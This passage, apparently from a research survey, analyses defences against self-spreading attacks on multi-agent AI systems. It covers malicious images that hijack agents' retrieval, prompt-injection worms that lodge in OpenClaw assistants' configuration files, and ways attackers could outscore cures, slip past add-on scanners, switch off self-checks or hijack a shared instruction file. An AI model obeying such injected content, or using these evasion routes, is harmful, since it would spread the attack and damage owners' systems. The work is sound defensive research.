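Wu and colleagues argue that a cure exists for any malicious image. The attacker needs an image that scores highly in retrieval and makes the model produce a particular harmful output. The defender needs only the high score, so it can search a much larger set of images, and the best of these scores at least as well as the attacker's best.

The formal statement guarantees only that some image scores at least as high as the malicious one, and the malicious image itself meets that condition. A useful cure must be harmless and score strictly higher. The argument still makes such an image likely, because being harmless is a much looser requirement than producing one exact harmful sentence.

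Even if a cure exists, the defender may not find it in time. The search takes computation, requires the encoder, and may stop at an image that scores only slightly better, which makes recovery slow. When nearly all agents are infected, the cured share initially grows at a relative rate of about (ε − η)/2 per round. If ε exceeds η by 0.6, the cure takes about 16 rounds to spread from one agent in 128 to half of them. If the difference is 0.1, it takes about 97 rounds, which is longer than the experiment.

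An attacker can respond to a cure with a new malicious image. In one test, Wu and colleagues let the attacker obtain the cure and adjust it until the new version outscored the original cure and caused harm again. The attacker released this image at round 65 of 128, starting a second outbreak that peaked much lower than the first, partly because the cure already circulating was hard to outscore.

This result is encouraging, but the attacker replied only once. Ma and colleagues object that the attack and the cure are optimized for the same retrieval objective, so an attacker can train an image that is easier to retrieve. The experiment suggests that each reply gets harder for the attacker. Even so, the defender must wait each time for a defended agent to receive the new image, and irreversible harm accumulates with each outbreak.

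### What the cure needs from other agents

A defender with four agents can cure the rest only because they all choose what to send by comparing retrieval scores, using encoders that the defender can study. Many assistants do not work this way. Those that Zha and Wang describe load certain instruction files at the start of every session, whatever the task, so a cure can't displace those files by getting a higher retrieval score.

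The other agents also save every image they receive and send images on without being asked. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's study of phones varied the share of owners willing to forward messages, from 20% to 100%. More forwarding helped both the malicious and the beneficial worm, but on balance it lowered the share of vulnerable, cooperating phones that caught the malicious one. Making phones immune lowered this share far more, partly because immune phones still forwarded the beneficial worm.

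An AI agent that refuses all images from strangers would also be immune, but its immunity would be less useful because it would block the cure too. This is good for its owner and does no harm as long as the filter stops the attack. But if most owners install filters that block the cure and let a new attack through, the defender can no longer reach their agents.

It also matters whether clean agents pick up the cure. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy compared a beneficial worm that protected clean phones with one that only cleaned infected ones. When the worm only cleaned infected phones, the number of phones ever infected was at least ten times higher. Wu and colleagues describe clean agents passing the cure along like any other harmless image. But the cure gets much of its priority from malicious content in an agent's history. Clean agents have no such content, so the cure may protect them less reliably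 than it cures infected agents.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested both the attack and the cure in a single environment. They expect Cowpox to work in most environments where the attack works, because the two use almost the same mechanism. This is plausible for other systems that share images. For text attacks, the equivalent cure would be a harmless instruction that agents obey and copy, but developers are training models to ignore such instructions.

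A plain warning might work better against text attacks. In one transcript from *Mind Viruses*, an agent told another that it had flagged the other's first message as a potential mind virus. The sender of such a warning doesn't need to know how the recipient's retrieval system works, but the recipient has to believe the warning, and an attacker can send false ones too.

### Less variety in what agents discuss

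If agents retrieve a cure image over a malicious one, they will sometimes retrieve it over ordinary images too. Wu and colleagues attribute the risk of monotonous conversations to the fact that defended agents tend to release only one or two cure images. They suggest switching off retrieval in these agents occasionally and making them release cures based on different pictures.

Ma and colleagues, whose own reruns of Cowpox had mixed success in controlling infection, measured the loss of variety in the images agents retrieve. They used retrieval entropy, which is high when agents retrieve many different images and zero when they all retrieve the same one. By round 64, systems with the cure had accumulated 41–60% as much entropy as a system that was never attacked, depending on the attack. Undefended systems had accumulated 27–29% as much.

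Because these totals include the outbreak, the attack must have caused part of the loss. If the variety in a clean system stays roughly constant from round to round, the published figures imply that systems with the cure had 30–63% of normal variety in the second half of the runs. Infections were mostly falling or gone by then, so the cure probably reduces variety by itself. With three other models, the cure restored almost none of the lost variety. On InternVL2-8B, for example, the system kept 18% with the cure and 14% without it, although the cure also left many of those agents infected.

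Ma and colleagues argue that variety must fall almost to zero as the cure takes over, assuming that cured agents nearly always retrieve it, but their measurements do not show a drop that large. In a separate measure, the meanings of conversations in systems with the cure were spread about as widely as in a clean system, though the average meaning had shifted. The agents seem to have kept having varied conversations, but about a narrower set of pictures.

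How much this matters depends on the agents' work. Agents that chat about pictures for a simulation may lose little. An agent that has to find the right photograph for an insurance claim fails if it retrieves the cure instead. The cure also cannot bring back pictures lost during the outbreak. Wu and colleagues can only have the defended agents back up data during normal chats, so the backup misses anything the other agents never sent them.

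## Defences that run on every agent or read every message

A defender who can reach every agent doesn't need a cure that spreads. Each agent can check and clean its own memory, a monitor can read all the messages and cut off suspicious agents, or the owner can change the format of the agents' messages to each other. In published tests, several of these defences kept attack rates low. But they had access to the whole system, and much of their benefit may depend on it.

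### How an agent can find an infection in its own memory

Ma and colleagues designed FLP to detect a side effect of the Agent Smith attack. An infected agent retrieves the malicious image whatever it plans to discuss, so its conversations become repetitive. Each agent checks for this repetition by holding practice conversations with itself before it chats with other agents.

The agent takes on several invented personas, four by default, each with its own name, gender and personality, and pairs them off. In each pair, one persona writes a plan, retrieves an image from the agent's real album and asks a question about it, and the other answers. No other agent sees these exchanges. The agent then calculates two measures of variety.

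The first is retrieval entropy, which the researchers also used to measure the loss of variety under Cowpox:

E = −Σ P log P

P is the share of practice retrievals that picked a given image, and the sum covers every image picked. If all the retrievals pick the same image, E is 0. If four retrievals pick four different images, E is about 1.39, using natural logarithms.

Semantic diversity measures how much the conversations differed in meaning:

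S = 1 − average similarity between two practice conversations

An encoder turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the conversations can be compared. S is 0 if all the conversations mean the same thing.

The agent treats itself as infected only if retrieval entropy and semantic diversity both fall below thresholds taken from clean systems. Requiring both reduces false alarms. In one test, retrieval entropy alone wrongly flagged 12.3% of clean agents, semantic diversity alone flagged 7.5%, and the combination flagged 6.8%.

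The personas have to differ. FLP found 95% of infected agents when they varied, but only 23% when they were all identical. It also found more infected agents with more personas, rising from 7.5% with two to 91% with four and 99% with six. Four personas took twice as long to run as one, and six took about three times as long.

An agent that finds itself infected still has to work out which image to delete. It compares the average meaning of its practice conversations with the average from the previous round. A large change suggests that the malicious image has just arrived, so the agent deletes its newest image and chat record.

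A small change suggests that the image has been in the album for some time, so the agent searches for it. It repeats the practice conversations with each half of the album in turn. It splits any group that looks infected and tests the parts, but if the group has three images or fewer, it deletes the group instead. For example, an album of ten splits into two groups of five, and an infected group of five splits into two and three. If every test gives the right result, the agent deletes at most two harmless images when removing one malicious image.

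The tests are sometimes wrong. Ma and colleagues tried the clean-up on 1,000 agents, 80% of which had one or two malicious images. FLP removed 97.7% of the malicious images, but it also deleted 19.4% of the harmless ones. Deleting the newer half of every album without a search removed only 51.7% of the malicious images.

False alarms could be a problem when nobody is attacking the system. Across different versions of the attack, FLP wrongly flagged about 6–7% of clean agents. At that rate, seven to nine agents in a clean system of 128 would start deleting or searching each round. With the main model, LLaVA-1.5, this did not measurably reduce the variety of retrieved images. With InternVL2-8B, the system kept only 54% of normal variety by round 64. No agent was ever infected, so FLP probably caused the loss. Cowpox did worse, with only 18% of normal variety remaining.

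FLP depends on attacks making agents repetitive. Ma and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because an attack that triggers reliably tends to produce the same behaviour each time, but they did not test an attack designed to avoid it. Both measures might stay close to normal if an attacker used an image that was retrieved only for certain topics, or planted a preference for Coca-Cola, which would rarely come up in conversation.

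### Why FLP looks so much better than Cowpox

Ma and colleagues compared FLP and Cowpox on eight versions of the image attack, with 128 agents and 64 rounds. At most seven agents (5.47%) were ever infected with FLP, while the share ended near 100% in many settings with Cowpox.

The defences had very different access. FLP ran on all 128 agents, including the four that held the malicious image at the start. These four checked their albums before the first chat and usually deleted the image, so in five of the eight versions the attack ended before any agent had chatted, and no agent ever counted as infected. The other three were among the four versions in which FLP had missed more than 4% of infected agents in a separate detection test. The headline result therefore mainly shows how well infected agents can detect their own infection, and is much weaker evidence of how well FLP contains an attack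 that is already spreading.

It also assumes that an attacker who can write to an agent's album leaves that agent's defence running. A real attacker might switch FLP off in the first agent or put the image back after each check.

Cowpox can't act until the image reaches a defended agent, so it does worst on the share of agents ever infected. In Wu and colleagues' tests with four defended agents, that share had already reached 84–91% by round 32, so a figure near 100% by round 64 is not very different.

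Ma and colleagues do not state how many agents ran Cowpox in their rerun. They use the same system configuration as earlier work, which suggests four, but the infection rates don't confirm this. The currently infected share peaked at 41% under one version of the attack, close to the original result with 16 defended agents, and at 75% under another, which is typical of the original results with four.

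The rerun also started with four infected agents, while the original tests normally started with one. By the spread equation, this gives the attack a head start of about five rounds. The head start probably explains little of the difference between the defences, since Wu and colleagues found that starting with as many as 16 infected agents barely changed the peak. Having to clean four agents instead of one also made FLP's task slightly harder.

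The comparison on other models is less reliable. InternVL2-8B and InstructBLIP-7B have the same infection figures as each other in every column, both with Cowpox and with no defence. Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

A fairer test would run both defences on the same agents. If all 128 agents ran Cowpox, the first agent to receive the image could make a cure straight away, and the share of agents ever infected would probably be far lower than in the published comparison. If only four agents ran FLP, the other 124 could remove the image only by forgetting it.

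### FLP on 3%, 50% or 90% of agents

Ma and colleagues did not test FLP on only some of a system's agents, so the estimates here are inferred from the coverage rule. The estimates use the default values β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, and assume that an agent with FLP always deletes the malicious image before its next chat. Such an agent never passes the image on, so it counts as shielded. The estimates in the table also assume that the attack starts in four randomly chosen agents.

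| Agents running FLP | Chance that all four starting agents run it | Early spread of the attack | Lasting share of agents carrying the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 128 (3%) | Almost zero | Doubles every 2.4 rounds | 72% |
| 64 of 128 (50%) | 6% | Doubles every 7 rounds | 25% |
| 115 of 128 (90%) | 65% | Halves every 12 rounds | 0% |

FLP does almost nothing to protect the population when only 3% of agents run it. Four agents running FLP would leave about 92 agents carrying the image, while four running Cowpox reduced the share of currently infected agents to 2–3% by round 50. The published ranking would therefore probably reverse for a defender who controls only four agents.

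With 50% of agents protected, the attack spreads much more slowly but still persists in half of the unprotected agents. With 90% protected, it dies out as long as agents forget the image. If they never forget it, the attack can still spread through the 13 unprotected agents.

If FLP could never detect the attack in one agent out of ten, the required coverage would rise from 75% to 83%, as with any shield that is 90% effective. An occasional miss does little harm, because the agent checks itself again before the next chat.

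The few agents that run FLP would still benefit from it, though less than the comparison with Cowpox suggests. FLP checks an agent's album between chats but does not inspect images that arrive during a chat, so an agent that receives the image from an infected partner may give a harmful answer before its next self-check. If 72% of agents carry the image, this would happen in about 29% of rounds. An unprotected agent would misbehave roughly twice as often, because it could also retrieve the image from its own album when it was the questioner. Even one harmful response may be unacceptable if the agent can delete files or send money.

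### False memories and their effect on cooperation

Peigné and colleagues wrote passive and active versions of their false memory. In one passive example, the agent remembers ignoring an urgent order to flood the laboratory. In one active example, it remembers warning a colleague after receiving an order to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

In each run of the simulated laboratory, the attacker waited for two ordinary messages and then told one agent to arrange a dangerous mixture of chemicals. The researchers recorded whether the laboratory exploded. None of the false memories mentioned explosions. For comparison, in other runs the researchers gave agents general safety instructions. One version told agents to watch for attacks, and the other told them to watch for attacks and warn each other.

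In a separate experiment, the researchers measured cooperation by asking agents to do unusual but harmless things. The results in the table are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence on all seven agents | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive false memory | 83% | 88% |
| Active false memory | 90% | 88% |
| Passive safety instructions | 87% | 52% |
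| Active safety instructions | 88% | 61% |

On average, only the safety instructions produced the trade-off between security and cooperation that Peigné and colleagues describe. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active instructions and the passive false memory both prevented every explosion. The active instructions cut acceptance of harmless requests from 92% to 17%, while acceptance stayed at 92% with the false memory.

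Each explosion figure in the table comes from 180 runs. The benefit of the active memory is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller benefit of the passive memory could be. The effect also varied by model. With GPT-4o mini, half of the runs ended in an explosion with or without the passive memory, while the active memory cut this to 14%. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, since an agent could accept all of them and still work badly with other agents.

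It is hard to tell from these tests how well a false memory protects a single agent. In one run that the researchers illustrate, an agent called Edison had the active memory but followed the malicious instructions anyway. The attack failed because the agents Edison contacted, which also had the memory, were suspicious and warned the others. If Edison's colleagues had been unprotected, the same lapse might have led to an explosion.

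### Marking messages from other agents

Lee and Tiwari tested message tagging, which marks each agent's reply so that the next agent doesn't take it for a user's instruction. They found that neither the marker nor existing defences were enough alone, but combining them gave strong protection. The marker may fall short alone because a model can recognise that a sentence came from another agent and still obey it.

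Their attack tests also show when one resistant agent can protect others. The researchers arranged agents in a chain and varied how much of the message history each agent could read. When all agents could read the full history, an attack could get past an agent that ignored it, because later agents read the original text themselves. When each agent read only part of the history, from the agents before it, a single resistant agent could stop the attack, and attack success was about 20% lower. A defender who controls one agent in a chain with partial history can therefore protect every agent after it, if that agent reliably refuses to pass on malicious instructions.

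### Monitors that read every reply

BlindGuard runs outside the agents and compares their replies. After each round, it turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers. It combines that list with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole system, then scores the agent by how much it differs from the others. Before the next round, it cuts the links of the agents with the highest scores so that no other agent reads their messages.

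Miao and colleagues trained BlindGuard without examples of real attacks. They took conversations from clean systems, added random noise to the numbers representing some replies, and trained a small neural network to separate the altered replies from the rest. G-Safeguard, a monitor trained on labelled attacks, usually did better on the types of attack it had seen, but BlindGuard did better on types that were new to G-Safeguard. On those, BlindGuard ranked a compromised agent as more suspicious than a normal one 73–79% of the time, compared with 60–64% for G-Safeguard.

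In most tests, BlindGuard cut attack success rates by roughly half or more. With GPT-4o mini agents in a star network, for instance, it reduced the success rate of misleading prompts about common-sense questions from 50% to 22% after three rounds. In systems of 50 agents, it reduced the success rate of an attack on agents' memories from 21% to 4%. The monitor added only about two seconds to three rounds that otherwise took 32 seconds.

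BlindGuard also left the accuracy of clean systems almost unchanged. However, all the agents in those tests answered the same question, so the others could easily make up for a few isolated agents. A company whose agents each do a different job would be disrupted more if the monitor isolated its only billing agent.

Zhou and colleagues designed INFA-Guard because agents that have already accepted false information can keep spreading it after a monitor isolates the original attackers. In their tests, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for attacks through tools when the defence removed only the attackers than when it also treated the infected agents.

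INFA-Guard gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. It uses the agent's latest reply, how much that reply differs from the previous one, and the average of the agent's replies so far. It also uses the contact network. An agent can be infected only by a neighbour, so if INFA-Guard flags an agent whose neighbours all appear clean, it either clears that agent or rechecks the neighbours.

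INFA-Guard then replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of an agent that looks safe, and uses a language model to remove malicious content from infected agents' replies. With GPT-4o mini agents, attacks through tools made 67.5% of agents misbehave without a defence and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. Misleading prompts about common-sense questions made 59.3% misbehave without a defence and 23.3% with INFA-Guard. In systems of 50 agents, INFA-Guard cut the share of misbehaving agents from 17.3% to 9.2%. BlindGuard achieved a larger reduction at that size, but the undefended rates differed and the tests are not directly comparable.

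Both monitors act only after agents have produced their first replies, so they can't prevent harm in the opening round. INFA-Guard also needs labelled training records, which few real systems are likely to have.

### When a monitor can isolate only a few agents

Miao and colleagues ran one test that directly limited what the defender could do. Three agents were compromised, but BlindGuard could isolate only two. The table compares attack success after three rounds when BlindGuard could isolate two agents and when it could isolate three. Attack success without a defence is identical in both tests, which suggests that both used MMLU, a set of exam questions.

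| Network | No defence | Two agents isolated | Three agents isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tree | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| Star | 39% | 27% | 20% |
| Random links | 41% | 34% | 27% |

On average, isolating three agents lowered attack success by about 16 percentage points and isolating two lowered it by about 10, so isolating one fewer agent removed over a third of the benefit. With random links, attack success also kept rising, from 24% after the first round to 34% after the third, because at least one compromised agent always remained connected.

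BlindGuard still read every reply in this test, so the test shows only the effect of limited control over the agents. A defender that controls four of 128 agents also cannot read every reply.

A network's shape can make up for some detection mistakes. Miao and colleagues describe a case in a star network where BlindGuard wrongly flagged the harmless central agent. Cutting its links stopped the attack anyway, because the compromised agent had no other route to the other agents.

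### Signed messages

A cryptographic signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested signatures in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Every message between agents carried a signature and a record of the agents that had contributed to it, and recipients quarantined any message without a valid signature.

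Injections sent through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time before signing and 2.8% afterwards. The success rate of attacks that manipulated the coordinating agent fell from 28% to 18%. Signing had no effect on malicious user input (19% success) or malicious text returned by tools (43%), as one would expect, since neither arrives in a message from another agent.

Signing probably helps much less against propagating attacks than the 2.8% figure suggests. An infected agent still has a valid key, so if it copies malicious instructions into its next report, it will sign the report as usual and the recipient will find the signature valid. Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to injected text being unable to forge a signature, but that doesn't explain how signing would stop a compromised agent that signs malicious text with its own key. The record of contributors might help a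 defender trace the attack afterwards.

They also combined signing with filters on each agent's inputs and outputs, limits on tool use, and a monitor for unusual traffic. They report that the overall success rate of injection attacks fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their figures for each attack type average 3.2%. The researchers used a fixed set of 50 malicious inputs for each of 14 attack types, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often.

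### What still works when only a few owners install it

None of these studies tested a defence on only a small share of agents. The table therefore uses how each defence works to give the likely result for an owner who installs it when most other owners do not.

| Defence | Does it still protect the owner's agent? | Does it help other agents? |
|---|---|---|
| FLP | Partly; it cleans the album but not until the chat is over | Slightly, because the agent stops passing the image on |
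| False memory | Probably, since it changes how the agent reacts to any message | Perhaps, if the agent warns them and they listen |
| Message tagging | No, because the marker goes on the agent's own replies | Yes, if they recognise the marker |
| BlindGuard | No, unless the owner can see enough other agents to compare | No |
| INFA-Guard | Hardly; finding infections depends on seeing the agent's neighbours | Slightly, if it still cleans the agent's replies |
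| Signed messages | Only if the agent refuses unsigned messages | No, unless they check signatures |

False memories look like the best of these defences for an owner who wants to protect a single agent, because they require only one change to that agent's memory and no help from anyone else. The owner has little reason to tag the agent's replies, since tagging benefits the agents that read them. The owner could instead mark every incoming message as coming from another agent, which would protect the owner's agent without the senders' help.

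Monitors fail more dangerously, because a partial view can make them flag the wrong agents. Suppose BlindGuard sees four agents, and three are infected and give similar answers. The clean agent's answer would differ from the rest, so BlindGuard would give that agent the highest score. The same could happen with a full view if most of the system were already infected. INFA-Guard might instead clear an infected agent that caught the attack from a neighbour outside the monitor's view, because all the neighbours it can see might look clean.

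The usefulness of signing depends on how many agents adopt it. If 3% of agents sign their messages and agents are paired at random, fewer than one chat in a thousand is between two signing agents. That share rises to about 25% when half of agents sign and about 81% when 90% do. An early adopter would gain almost nothing from signing if it accepted unsigned messages, and would lose contact with nearly all other agents if it quarantined them.

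Agents do not usually choose partners at random, though. A group of companies that mostly exchange messages with one another could all adopt signing and treat outside messages as untrusted, even if their agents are a tiny share of the total. Signing would stop outsiders from posing as members, but an infected member could still pass the attack to the rest of the group.

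## Control points outside the agents

Many agents run the same software, install add-ons from the same registry, send messages over the same platforms and rely on the same few models. Whoever runs one of these shared services can change what thousands of agents do without owning any of them. A defender who controls only a few agents may do better by asking these providers to act. The table shows what each party could do about an attack spreading among personal assistants like those built on OpenClaw.

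| Control point | Who holds it | What the holder can block | What the holder cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software defaults | Maintainers of the agent software | Risky actions, on every copy whose owner updates it and keeps the default | Conversations, and which agents are infected |
| Add-on registry | The registry's operator | New installations of a malicious add-on | What installed copies do |
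| Messaging platform | The company that runs it | Messages, accounts and very fast sending | Agents' memories, and messages with end-to-end encryption |
| Model | The provider that hosts it | Requests that look malicious, from every agent using the model | Agents that use other models, and whether an owner wanted a given instruction |
| Network | An employer or internet provider | Connections to particular addresses | The text of most messages, because it is encrypted |

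The best evidence concerns software defaults, because the AgentWorm study tested OpenClaw's own security settings and then checked how many owners used them.

### The AgentWorm trials

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials of AgentWorm against unmodified OpenClaw assistants on an isolated network. The attack arrived through a web page, an add-on or a direct message, and was meant to make the assistant do one of three harmful things, such as collecting information about its owner's computer. They tested each combination of route and harmful action 50 times on each of five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the assistant stored the malicious content in its configuration file, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and passed the content on. 63% of trials succeeded.

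Attacks through add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Add-on attacks succeeded in 53% of trials even against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model.

Infected assistants did not recover on their own. In another 90 trials, the researchers restarted each infected assistant five times, and the malicious content survived every restart. The projected infection levels therefore depend heavily on how often owners remove infections. If they rarely do, the attack nears its long-term level within seven or eight cycles on the least resistant model. Even if owners remove half of infections per cycle, an attack with the average success rate persists whenever each assistant contacts at least two others. The attack would probably spread more slowly in real channels, where other messages compete for an assistant's attention and people may notice odd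 requests.

### Written warnings, command limits and sandboxing

The researchers tested defences on four of the models. They took three sets of written warnings from advice that OpenClaw users share. The strongest set explicitly forbade changes to configuration files and cut the attack success rate from 65% to 37%. A general call for caution lowered the rate only to 55%. Telling assistants to treat outside content as data, never as instructions, lowered it to 53%, which is too close to 55% to show a real difference.

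Warnings are inherently weak here because, once malicious content is in the configuration file, the assistant reads it alongside the owner's warning and gives both the same authority. It often followed the attacker's instructions because they were more specific.

OpenClaw also has controls that do not rely on the model's judgement. An owner can limit which system commands the assistant may run, or ban them altogether. An owner can also turn on sandboxing, which runs the assistant's tools in a container so that their file changes do not reach the real configuration file. The table shows how far the attack got in 180 trials of each.

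| Stage of the attack | No defence | Commands limited | Sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant stored the malicious content | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Assistant carried out the harmful action | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Assistant passed the content on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Limiting system commands blocked the harm but hardly affected the spread, because assistants save files and send messages through other tools. By the study's definition, the attack's overall success rate was zero, which is misleading. An infected assistant would still infect other people's assistants while its owner saw nothing wrong, and an attack that could do harm without system commands would work as before.

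Sandboxing stopped both the harm and the spread. It should also be more reliable than a warning that happened to work in 180 trials, because it doesn't depend on whether the malicious content persuades the model. However, the protection depends on the owner's settings. OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandboxing* lists three levels of access to the assistant's real workspace: none (the default), read-only, and full. With full access, a malicious change could presumably reach the configuration file again, and an owner might choose that level just so the assistant can edit documents there. The trials also measured spread in a fresh conversation, so they don't rule out an assistant passing content on within the conversation where it arrived.

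### What owners had switched on

On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected all 104 OpenClaw settings files they could find in GitHub's public index, and could analyse 82 of them. Fourteen of these came from active deployments, and 36 were backups of settings that users had previously run. None of these 50 files limited commands or turned on sandboxing.

In 29 of the 36 backups, the assistant required authentication from anyone connecting to it. Authentication keeps strangers from logging in, but it doesn't block malicious content in a message, web page or add-on that the assistant is already allowed to read.

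The sample of fifty files is small and not random. At the 95% confidence level, finding none in 36 backups is consistent with a true rate of up to 10%, and finding none in 14 active deployments is consistent with a rate of up to 23%. Companies rarely publish their settings, and careful owners may be less likely to put a settings file on GitHub. Some owners may also run the whole program on a separate machine, which the file would not show.

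In their survey, Zhang and colleagues searched for sandboxing under a setting called `tools.sandbox`, but the documentation as of July 2026 puts the switch under `agents.defaults.sandbox` or in an individual agent's entry. If the switch was already there in April, the survey could have missed owners who used it.

The main conclusion would hold even with a fairly large error, though. With five contacts per cycle and the average success rate, the coverage rule requires sandboxing about 68% of assistants if owners clean up half of infections each cycle, and about 98% if they clean up 5%. Coverage would be far too low even if the survey missed one owner in five.

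Tightening the settings also takes up owners' time. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before giving up and returning to an older version. Ready-made settings don't help much either. Of 393 personality files that users share as templates, 55% contained no security instructions, and almost none included instructions for the assistant to protect its own configuration.

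### Why the decision moves to the maintainers

If even security-conscious owners leave sandboxing off, persuading owners one at a time is unlikely to produce high coverage. The maintainers could reach most of them by changing the default, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw ship with sandboxing on.

In July 2026, OpenClaw's documentation still described sandboxing as "off by default". OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that assistants also run commands on the owner's computer without asking, unless the owner tightens the settings. The maintainers have since added a middle option, in which an automatic reviewer can approve low-risk commands and refers doubtful ones to a person. OpenClaw's *Safer than YOLO auto mode for exec approvals* recommends this option for businesses but adds, "We are not forcing that switch yet."

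They have changed other defaults. The software now restricts incoming direct messages by default on all the messaging services it supports, according to the release notes for *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (OpenClaw, 2026). A test version released at the end of March blocks the installation of add-ons if a scan finds critical problems, unless the owner overrides it (OpenClaw, 2026). Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier March version, so the add-on route may work less well now.

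Their tests of Hermes Agent, a separately developed program that already scanned add-ons, suggest that scanning helps only moderately. The scanner blocked the original attack every time, but after the researchers adapted the attack, it passed the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. On OpenClaw with the same model, the add-on route succeeded 91% of the time. Hermes also loads an add-on's full text only when the agent needs it, which accounts for part of the reduction.

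Maintainers have reasons to hesitate over sandboxing. It needs extra software, and OpenClaw's sandbox has no network connection by default, so an assistant cannot install programs inside it. If sandboxing broke too many everyday tasks, owners might turn it off and leave it off.

A new default also reaches only the owners who update. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reported that most owners of machines vulnerable to the Code Red worm took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and that thousands had not fixed it after six weeks. A default is therefore most useful if maintainers set it before an outbreak.

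### Registries, platforms, models and networks

The operator of an add-on registry can stop everyone from installing a malicious add-on by removing it. OpenClaw's main registry, ClawHub, scans add-ons automatically but doesn't require human review. According to the United Nations University post *From laptop to organization deploying OpenClaw at scale without forking it*, 12% of the community add-ons on ClawHub contained malicious code.

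AgentWorm's most successful route is also one of the easiest to block. Every infected assistant recommends the same add-on, so removing it would stop further spread by that route, though assistants that had already installed it would stay infected. The web route has a similar weakness, because every assistant passes on the same link and the company hosting the page can take it down. The attacker could publish a new add-on or page, but infected assistants would keep recommending the old one unless the attacker could update them.

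Messaging platforms can limit how fast an account sends messages to new contacts. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to do this on every computer, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much effect on ordinary use, though the worm would still grow exponentially. A platform could impose this limit on all its accounts at once, which would give owners and maintainers more time to respond.

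Model providers can reach many agents because many owners use the same few models. Four of the five models in the AgentWorm trials were among the ten that OpenClaw users ran most through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Better training could help, since the attack's success rate varied widely between models. But training a model only to refuse harmful actions may produce more agents that pass on the malicious content without acting on it. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the harmful action in 48% of trials and passed the content on in 55%.

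An employer can restrict the addresses that agents on its network may contact. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, an add-on that intercepts connections to any address outside an approved list. This should stop an assistant from fetching an attacker's web page. However, the default list includes ClawHub and Telegram, so an attack could still arrive through a malicious ClawHub add-on or a Telegram message. A stricter list is possible, but an assistant would be of little use if it could not reach its owner's messaging service.

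### Moltbook's shared instruction file

An OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, by installing an add-on. The add-on tells the agent to fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied over 120,000 agents on the platform for 40 days. They identified six changes to the instructions from archived copies of Moltbook's files and compared the agents' behaviour before and after.

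Firm limits, such as a cap on the posting rate, changed behaviour immediately. After a redesign of the instruction file in early March, posts per day fell by half. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the agents' checklist. The study had no comparison group, so other events may have contributed, but the changes were abrupt and matched the new instructions.

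Moltbook's operator could therefore respond to an outbreak by adding a step for agents to delete a particular malicious entry. Agents running normally would fetch it within half an hour, and the operator would not need to own any of them. The step should be concrete, since these agents largely ignored general advice.

An attacker who broke into the server could use the same file to give every agent a malicious instruction in the same half hour, without the attack having to spread from agent to agent. Owners could protect themselves by having their agents follow a saved copy of the file that somebody had checked, but those agents would then miss emergency fixes.

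The holder of a control point might not use it well. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that leaked passwords and access keys, along with discussions of how to attack computers, stayed up on Moltbook. The agents did little to flag bad content, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

Filtering out instructions automatically would remove a lot of ordinary conversation. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) found language that could prompt action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Their word list included "use" and "should", so most of these posts were probably harmless, and the data do not show whether any agent did what a post suggested. Such posts also drew more warnings from other agents, which is mildly encouraging, although a warning helps only if agents read it before they act.

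### Reaction time and placement in internet worms

After the Code Red worm spread in 2001, Moore and colleagues studied similar control points by simulating a worm like it among 360,000 vulnerable machines. They calculated how quickly defenders had to react to keep infections below 1% after 24 hours. They based these reaction times on unusually bad outbreaks, because a defence that copes only with average ones will often fail.

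They compared two ways to block the worm. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, while content filtering drops any traffic that contains the worm's code. If every machine took part, blacklisting worked only if defenders listed each infected machine within 20 minutes. Content filtering worked if it began within two hours of the first infection, because one description of the worm was enough to block every copy. For a worm ten times as fast, even keeping infections to 10% required defenders to react within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with content filtering.

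The more often agents interact, the less time there is to stop an attack. If each cycle in the AgentWorm projection took 30 minutes, the interval on Moltbook, an attack starting from one assistant with the least resistant model would reach about 600 of 40,000 assistants in two hours. Half an hour later, it would have reached nearly five times as many. A maintainer who needed a day to release a fix would be far too late.

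Moore and colleagues also tested where to put the filters, using a map of 11,582 networks. Customer networks, such as those of companies and universities, could filter only their own incoming and outgoing traffic. With filters in 75% of them and a two-hour reaction time, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest network operators kept infections below 5%, because those operators carry traffic between other networks. Filters at the 100 largest operators worked better than filters at half of all customer networks (more than 5,000).

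Even well-placed filters have to cover nearly every path. Against a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, the 100 largest operators could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because about 1% of the paths between vulnerable machines bypassed their filters.

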